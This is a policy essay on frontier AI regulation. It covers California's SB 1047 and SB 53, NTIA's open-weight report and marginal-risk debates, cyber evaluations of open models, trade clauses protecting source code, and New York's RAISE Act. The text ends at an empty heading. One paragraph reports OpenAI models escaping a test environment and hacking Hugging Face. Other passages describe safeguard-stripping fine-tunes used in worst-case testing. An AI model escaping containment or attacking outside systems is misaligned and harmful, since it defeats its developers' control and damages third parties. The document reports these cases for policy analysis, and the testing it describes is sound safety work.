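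In his veto message, Newsom mentioned innovation but not prison, the shutdown duty, open-source models or companies leaving. Li, Engine and Y Combinator had also called the threshold arbitrary, but they wanted fewer companies to face duties. Newsom's first reason would support a broader law, since one that reached small, specialised models would have covered many more startups than SB 1047. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

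His second reason is the one France, Germany and Italy had used against the EU's AI Act, and it has the same weakness when applied to deliberate misuse.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He then appointed a group of experts to work out better rules. Its three leaders were Li and, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li's AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported, but her op-ed against the bill had identified her only as a computer scientist. World Labs would have had to spend almost half of that money on one training run before the bill applied to it, so her direct interest was small, but readers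 should have known about it.

### SB 53

The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, with its advice in mind. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026.

| Measure | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
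|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
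| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. A developer can comply with SB 53 by accurately publishing its safety plan, even if the plan is alarming, though customers and journalists may then demand an explanation.

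The new law addressed most of the startups' objections from 2024. A company above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue only has to meet lighter transparency requirements, and Andreessen Horowitz recommends revenue tests for AI laws in general. The law also has no release ban or shutdown requirement, so Meta had much less reason to close its models. Engine's complaint that startups would face a patchwork of state laws still applied. Startup investors made this their main argument in later campaigns, on which Andreessen Horowitz spent heavily.

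When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone, because the models were still in internal testing. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). SB 1047's duties would have begun before training. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if that raised the risk of a critical harm. If the escaped models were above its thresholds, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident within 72 hours.

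In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent audits of AI models. SB 1047 would already have required audits of the largest models.

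## The US Commerce Department's 2024 report on open-weight models

While California's legislature was amending SB 1047, the US Commerce Department was considering a question the bill raised, whether a government should ever stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. On 30 July 2024, a month before the legislature passed the bill, the department advised against restrictions for the time being and proposed that the government watch for evidence that would justify them.

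### The consultation and the recommendation

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these models as having at least tens of billions of parameters and being good at dangerous tasks, or easy to modify so that they are. Such tasks include helping non-experts build biological and similar weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on internet policy.

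NTIA (2024) asked for comments in February and received 332. One came from SIIA, a trade group with about 375 member companies (*Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment*, 2024). Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* lists others, including a joint letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted and a comment from researchers at Stanford and Princeton. Withers (2024), of the think tank CNAS, suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might make open models take longer to catch up with closed ones. Commenters generally agreed that the agency should judge open models by their marginal risk.

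NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It argued that restrictions would hinder outside safety research, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing models. But it also argued that a hands-off policy would leave the government unable to see new dangers coming. The agency chose monitoring because it could not tell whether open models carried more marginal risks than benefits. Its press release was more favorable to open models, with the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (NTIA, 2024).

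This conclusion suited a department that promotes American business, but the report also made recommendations that business might not like. It recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and require them where the law allowed, because closed models show what open ones will be able to do months or years later. It also recommended setting criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. Open-source developers avoided restrictions, and much of the proposed auditing would have applied to their closed competitors.

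### What would have changed the agency's mind

The NTIA wanted the government to choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare a response in case a model crossed it. It said the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit", which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

An appendix shows how the process might work for a model that helps people make weapons. It uses two indicators, the education a person would need and how easily they could buy the materials. If a model enables someone with a master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the appendix suggests that the government consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the model helps only people with doctorates, it suggests restricting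 only the materials. The NTIA offered these thresholds as illustrations and left the real ones to experts.

The agency also wanted to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, since nobody can withdraw an ability once it is in a downloadable model. But the report acknowledged that evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

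The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was becoming outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet it, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

### How to assess marginal risk

Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the open model available − risk with only closed models and existing tools

The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

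The best-known method for making such comparisons appeared the day after the NTIA's request for comment. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

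1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers use a model to search software for flaws they can exploit.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers already have automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and they layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
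4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open model. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, but a request to find flaws looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
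6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models, many of which ran on an ordinary laptop, had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, and victims had already suffered.

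Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. Opponents of restrictions can easily miss this distinction and treat a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence of safety when nobody has done the research.

### Objections to the marginal-risk test

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. When they use the second, each release raises the baseline for the next, so every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this the "boiling frog" effect.

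Three Chinese open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 show how quickly successive gains in capability can add up. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24 percent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached 54.4 percent in August, according to company figures in baeke.info (2026). Kimi K3 scored only 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, but the best score among open models more than doubled between June and August. These scores don't measure risk directly, and the danger may rise slowly for a while and then suddenly, when models become good enough to finish an attack.

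The usual reply is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, a developer who withholds a similar one protects almost nobody. This is a good reply for one developer deciding about one model. But a government writing a rule for many developers can affect the whole series of releases, so it should consider their combined effect. Even a single developer can add risk by releasing a model that is no more capable than existing ones. GovAI notes that accidents, such as bad health advice, increase with the number of users.

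The essay *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives. It also argues that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks, and that marginal-risk reasoning makes it normal not to. The NTIA had partly anticipated this criticism, writing in its report that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

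Developers cannot reverse an open release, which is a separate problem and a reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set lower danger thresholds for action on open models than on closed ones. The framework is an unusual source for this advice, because Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, co-wrote it.

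Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models of a certain ability help people outside AI companies do safety research and make the public more aware of the risks. Defenders also lose time while they wait. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more harmful but not more likely, so it cannot justify withholding a model that tests show to be weak.

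### Developers' tests of their own models

When the NTIA wrote its report, developers usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused dangerous requests. Those results are weak evidence of what the model can do after someone modifies it. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a harder test before publishing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained private copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

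OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions that mattered for the release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both questions. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher on one test than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and lower than o3 on the rest. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's best open model. It was worse at hacking than o3, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

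The comparison was unfavourable to gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to give every rival model the same harmful training. But Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, because their training data were limited and their tools were simple. They also warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases could add up to make open models dangerous.

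The American startup Thinking Machines did something similar in 2026 for its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and tested versions without safeguards, according to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, though the post reports no scores. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

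Z.ai was already closer to the frontier. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important cybersecurity benchmark. GLM-5.3 was still well behind on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4 percent against 78 percent for Mythos 5.

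Z.ai also said that the model had helped Chinese security teams find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981. This supports the argument that open models help defenders. But when baeke.info reported the figures, only 53 of the flaws were public. The rest were under embargo, which normally gives developers time to fix a flaw before it is announced. Two weeks gives them little time to fix so much software before anyone can download the model.

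### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now regularly evaluates Chinese open-weight models, the kind of monitoring the NTIA recommended. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

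CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps: average progress | Step 17 | 28.5 steps |
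| The same attack: completed attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. Kimi K3 succeeded once, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it was given initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks because nobody was defending it and alarms had no consequences. Still, a year earlier gpt-oss had failed every simulated attack it attempted without hints.

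The security company Irregular reported a similar change in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 solved long attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero at the end of 2025.

The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public cannot use the closed models that way, so the table understates the marginal risk of Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, but anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps out many amateurs but few governments or well-funded criminal groups.

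### Safeguards that survive modification

The case for open release would be much stronger if developers could build safeguards that users could not remove. In 2024 the NTIA found that experts had only a limited understanding of which safeguards worked. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's NIST, later found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models. But NIST (2026) adds that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

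The most promising approach is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Thinking Machines cites research in which this lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge without damaging unrelated abilities. OpenAI got less encouraging results when it roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model whose data OpenAI had not reduced. Both findings may be right, because halving the data is a milder step than removing dangerous documents altogether.

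Filtering training data is likely to help less with hacking than with biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific facts from particular documents, which a developer can leave out. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed at hacking for general reasons, such as using its time poorly or stopping too soon. Leaving those weaknesses unfixed would also make the model worse at ordinary work.

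### Whether the 2024 conclusion still follows

The NTIA's advice was reasonable in July 2024, when the agency could say that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did. The agency also doubted that hackers would bother to adopt open models. A year later, OpenAI was treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. This undermines Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that the balance between attack and defence would stay fairly stable.

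"Insufficient evidence" of cyberattack risk is therefore no longer a good reason for the government not to act on the most capable open models. The evidence still comes from tests rather than a major attack with an open model, but the NTIA wanted the government to act on early warnings. The public evidence on biological risk is thinner. OpenAI's reassuring study concerned a model from August 2025, and the best open models have improved a great deal since.

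This still doesn't justify a general American ban on open weights. A ban would not have stopped Moonshot AI or Z.ai, and it would have prevented the release of weaker American models such as Inkling, which apparently added little risk. If an American model would clearly surpass existing open ones, there is a stronger case for testing it before its developer publishes the weights, with a power to delay the release if the results are bad. In 2024, the NTIA recommended criteria for such testing.

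The government would need that power in advance. If open models can match a closed model's hacking ability in four months, as GLM-5.2 did, Congress is unlikely to notice the danger and pass a law in time. The NTIA's thresholds also require a way to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. NIST has published a draft guide to measuring this and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

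## Trade agreements that protect source code

Trade agreements may already limit what a government can demand when it wants to examine frontier models. Since 2018, several have barred governments from requiring foreign companies to disclose their source code, the text that programmers write, as a condition of selling their software. A country can escape such a clause only by getting the other members to agree to change it or by leaving the agreement, so a clause from 2018 can still constrain an AI law written in 2027.

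### The clause and its exceptions

The best-known source code clause is article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. It bars member countries from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", which fits almost any program.

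The trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), which eleven countries signed in 2018 and Britain later joined, has an older source code clause, article 14.17. The draft printed by IP-Watch (2015) covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Both the ban and its exception are narrower than the USMCA's. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, explains that a government may order a company to change code that breaks the law, but the exception gives the government no right to see the code.

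Europeans have since negotiated wider exceptions. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares two agreements in the table with the older texts.

| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Main exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Access by a regulator or court for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or legal case |
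| CPTPP, article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software | Changes to the code, without access |
| EU–UK, article 207 | Source code | Access for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting public safety online |
| UK–Ukraine, article 132-P | Source code and algorithms embedded in it | Access for regulators, courts and designated assessment bodies; the word "specific" is gone |

These clauses protect only companies from other member countries. The USMCA does not stop the US government from demanding OpenAI's source code, and the CPTPP gives American companies no direct protection because the United States never joined. Jayapal (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, objects that the USMCA's article 19.16 undermines American AI regulation and the right-to-repair laws that several states have begun to adopt. The article is a bigger problem for Canada and Mexico when it comes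 to frontier models, because most of the developers they might want to regulate are American.

### A request to inspect one suspect model

If a Canadian regulator suspected that an American company's model had helped someone attack a power grid, the USMCA would clearly allow the regulator to demand the code that runs the model, because the demand would be part of a specific investigation. The regulator's only extra duty would be to guard against unauthorised disclosure.

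The exception has two practical limits. Irion notes that it gives access only to government bodies, so independent auditors, academics and journalists cannot rely on it. Public Citizen (2025), an American campaign group, adds that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. This difficulty is serious when the fault is hidden, such as discrimination by a hiring program, but less so after an obvious event such as an attack on a power grid.

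It is less clear whether the CPTPP allows the same request. An Australian regulator investigating a Japanese model could argue that article 14.17 only bans making access to source code a condition of selling software, and that a demand made during an investigation is not such a condition. That argument is weaker if the regulator threatens to take the model off the market when the developer refuses.

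### A rule that every frontier model be examined before sale

Suppose Canada passes a law requiring an agency to examine every frontier model before it is sold there. Whether the law conflicts with a trade agreement's source code protections depends largely on what the agency asks for. It could read the developer's safety framework and test results, and run its own prompts on the model, without seeing any source code.

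Irion thinks the clause could restrict even some of this testing, because the interfaces that outsiders use to query a model are written in source code. Jones and colleagues also consider this interpretation possible. It seems strained, since a tester can use an interface without seeing its source code.

If the law did require source code, the ban would clearly apply, and the requirement would be allowed only if the exception covered it. Irion reads the American wording of the exception as covering case-by-case enforcement after a problem has appeared, which would rule out routine checks. Jones and colleagues cite the same criticism. But "inspection" and "examination" do not imply suspicion, and an agency could open a separate file on each model and call each examination specific. The word "specific" does seem to matter, because Jones and colleagues read the UK–Ukraine agreement, which omits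 it, as allowing checks before sale.

CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, told the US government that there was no credible evidence that the USMCA's digital rules would constrain any "reasonable" American law, enacted or proposed. This assurance comes from a lobby and concerns American law, so it would not help Canada much in a dispute.

A government found to have breached the source code clause can still invoke the exceptions that apply to the whole treaty. These excuse some measures that protect public order or human life and health, but the government has to prove that its measure qualifies. Irion expects a rule limited to high-risk systems to qualify more easily than a broad one, and she describes the separate exception for national security as easier to use. A law that required examining only frontier models, for dangers such as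 biological weapons, would therefore have a better chance of being excused than one that required audits of all software.

The clause's scope is also uncertain because the agreements do not define source code. Jones and colleagues think the term might include training data. Model weights are harder to count as source code, since no programmer writes them. CCIA has asked for a separate ban on demands for weights, which suggests that the existing clause does not clearly cover them.

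For AI safety, access to a model's weights probably matters more than access to its code. American academics who examined Volkswagen's software found the section that cheated on emissions tests, but no section of a language model's code shows whether the model can help build a weapon. Examiners have to test the model, and Jones and colleagues point out that access to the weights and the model's internal calculations allows more thorough testing.

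### Why exporters want the clause

Technology exporters introduced the clause to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company reveal its secrets to officials or a local partner as a condition of doing business. China is the usual example. Business groups also worry about theft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023) warned that mandates to disclose source code "enable malicious cyberactivity".

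Theft is a stronger concern for frontier models than for most software, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each government office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. This is a reason for officials to examine models on the developer's own computers, under strict security, rather than take copies, but the clause does not distinguish between the two.

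Critics, including Jones and colleagues, reply that the clause is aimed at governments that force companies to reveal their code, but those governments have not signed agreements containing it. They add that companies already have trade-secret and copyright protection. According to Irion, Europe, Japan and the United States put the clause in agreements with one another because they regard it as a "gold standard" and hope to build support for future negotiations with other countries. That is a reasonable negotiating strategy, but the clause constrains regulators in the countries that have signed.

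In Europe, the clause affected the AI Act before the law was public. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* quotes a Euractiv report on an internal European Commission note of 9 April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission's trade department thanked the digital department for amending the rules on technical documentation, and asked it to narrow the provisions on source code further to match the EU's agreement with Britain. Trade officials were limiting an AI regulator's powers in order to comply with a treaty that was a few months old, though the rules covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

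### The American reversal of October 2023

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed similar terms for a worldwide agreement on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 25 October 2023 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for these terms and for proposals to protect international data flows and ban requirements to store data locally. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023) reports that her office wanted to leave "enough policy space" for Congress to debate how to regulate large technology companies.

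The decision divided Tai's fellow Democrats. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called it "a win for China, plain and simple". Senator Elizabeth Warren praised Tai for resisting lobbyists who wanted to use trade deals to block regulation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the decision to be reversed, arguing that the rules stop other countries from using regulation to shut out American companies. The Coalition of Services Industries and the National Foreign Trade Council also criticised the decision, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). Opponents could claim a democratic mandate because the House had approved these trade objectives by 385 votes to 41, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

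Congress cast those votes well before ChatGPT, so few members can have been thinking about frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* welcomed the withdrawal because agencies might need information about algorithms before companies deploy them. Tai's decision is an example of trade officials making room for regulation against the wishes of business. But it did not amend the USMCA, so article 19.16 stayed in force.

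### Tariffs and European AI rules

The second Trump administration went back to opposing foreign digital rules. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers severe risks, so this was a direct objection to an AI safety measure. In August, Trump threatened countries with new tariffs and limits on chip exports if they had digital taxes or digital regulations of any kind that he considered discriminatory.

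CCIA reports that the EU promised to abandon network usage fees, which companies that send a lot of internet traffic, such as video services, pay to local internet providers. The EU made no concession on frontier models. Its later delay of the rules for high-risk AI suited Washington, but European companies and governments had also asked for it.

### Digital terms in the new trade deals

Smaller economies were less able to refuse such terms. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade deals with the United States, and Thailand reached a preliminary one. All three promised not to impose digital services taxes or discriminate against American online services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pushes for a US-Led Digital Economy That’s Free of Tariffs* (2025). Malaysia also agreed not to force American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge (Digital Policy Alert's *United States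 and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*).

A promise not to discriminate could affect AI safety rules that use a high compute threshold, because most companies above it are American. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) raises the question of whether discrimination depends on a law's effect or its intent, and whether a legitimate purpose counts as a defence. Malaysia secured a footnote affirming its right to regulate in the public interest, but the agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, Indonesia, Taiwan and several others have none.

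Indonesia's deal, signed in February 2026, relates most directly to AI oversight. Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* says the deal prohibits officials and independent experts from reviewing source code and algorithms as a condition of market access. An Indonesian rule like the hypothetical Canadian one could conflict with that ban. The deal's first reported effect was on news, though. A member of Indonesia's publisher rights committee said a mandatory rule on platforms had become voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation*.

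An American court has since struck down the emergency tariffs that gave the US government its leverage in these negotiations. The agreements remain in place, with some uncertainty, and the government is turning to other tariff laws to keep up the pressure, according to the law firm BLG (2026).

### The review of the North American agreement

The USMCA came up for review in 2026. In its comments to the US Trade Representative, CCIA asked for an annex on AI under which the three countries would:

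- not require developers to disclose model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application;
- avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers;
- not disadvantage models for being open or closed;
- accept one another's test results where they require an AI system to pass an assessment.

The first two requests matter most for safety. A ban on demanding weights would settle the main uncertainty about article 19.16 in the companies' favour, and CCIA's proposal did not mention an exception for investigations. The second request could threaten compute thresholds like those in the EU, California and South Korea, though a government could answer that a threshold based on risk is not arbitrary. Accepting other countries' test results could spare developers duplicate work without weakening safety, if the tests were good.

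In a 2026 Policy Options essay, the legal scholar Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran at one point calls the annex an American proposal, but his own account shows that CCIA requested it. He argues that CCIA's requests predict official policy, citing as evidence that the US Trade Representative listed Canada's "sovereign cloud" plans as a trade barrier in March 2026, a few months after CCIA complained about them. This is one example, and it concerns where governments keep their data. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* finds no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government texts, and lists a side letter on source code and weights only as a possibility.

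On 1 July the United States declined to extend CUSMA, which started a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk (2026), *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). In August the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that a separate deal with Canada would include "digital trade alignment", but the talks collapsed three days later. According to the trade lawyer Appleton (2026), in *They Already Had Almost Everything*, the digital demand in the final session was that Canada repeal a rule requiring streaming services to give Canadian programmes prominence. American officials dispute that account. The United States also wanted some say over Canada's future trade agreements. Malaysia had agreed to consult Washington before signing certain digital trade agreements, though its trade minister insisted that this did not require American approval (Malay Mail (2025)).

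By November 2026, industry's complaints about Canada concerned news, streaming and copyright (Collins, 2026, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*). Canada's former chief trade negotiator, Steve Verheul, expected the United States to keep pressing on digital issues (Karadeglija, 2026, *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*). Later that month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

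Canada had no frontier-model law for the United States to oppose, and its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025. Bajgiran therefore wants Canada to secure its right to regulate high-risk AI, with an exception to article 19.16 for preventive audits, before it negotiates anything else. He would limit the exception to audits that protect workers and consumers, so it would probably not cover testing whether a model can help with biological weapons unless Canada asked for that too.

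## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent against it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, less than nine months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The New York bill revived part of SB 1047, including a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. A political group financed largely by investors then spent more than $8 million to keep the bill's sponsor, state assemblyman Alex Bores, out of Congress.

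### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) put duties on "large developers". A company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on the compute to train such models. A model counted as a frontier model in either of two cases:

- its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute;
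- its developer distilled it from a model of that size, at a compute cost above $5 million.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but the Act gave private individuals no right to sue.

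Unlike SB 1047, the bill required neither yearly audits nor the ability to shut a model down.

### The AI Alliance's campaign

While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, the AI Alliance, which had also opposed SB 1047, published a campaign page saying that developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model, or on a model distilled from one, "would be regulated under the Act". That is wrong, because only large developers have duties under the bill, and a large developer must have spent $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a small model from a frontier model would legally have made a frontier model, but it would have to train 17 such models to become a large developer.

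The distillation clause mainly affected companies that were already large developers. Without it, a company could have distilled its biggest model into a much cheaper one with similar abilities and released the cheaper model without a safety protocol. An early version published by the New York State Senate had covered distilled models regardless of cost, so the $5 million figure that the Alliance attacked was a concession.

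The Alliance also warned of "steep liability" for large developers if other people used or modified their models to cause harm. The Act penalised developers for neglecting its duties. It counted a harm inflicted by someone else against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. If a criminal stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and built a weapon with its help, the developer could argue that this was never a probable result of the release. That defence would be much weaker if the developer's own tests had shown that the stripped model gave novices usable instructions.

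The Act did require such tests, since developers had to examine under the protocol whether misuse or modification could increase the risk of critical harm. This requirement and the release ban together made the bill harder on open models than on closed ones, as SB 1047 had been. The Alliance was right about that, but it exaggerated in suggesting that developers would have to foresee "every potential misuse".

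The Alliance said the bill had no exception for research and development or for internal use. It was right about internal use, because a company that used its own model for ordinary work was deploying it. The claim about research was mostly wrong, because the definition of deployment excluded training, developing and evaluating a frontier model. A laboratory could do all three before the pre-release duties began, though it would still have had to report safety incidents.

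On the page, the Alliance complained that foreign developers would be "out of scope" too. But the Act applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever its developer was based. Any company that trained a strong model for less than $100 million would have fallen outside the Act, whether it was Chinese or American. The difficulty of enforcing a fine in China would have been a stronger objection.

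The Alliance's most plausible argument was again that startups might lose access to open models. It reported that 71 percent of New York's AI startups build applications, but it did not estimate how many models the Act would have kept closed.

### What Hochul signed

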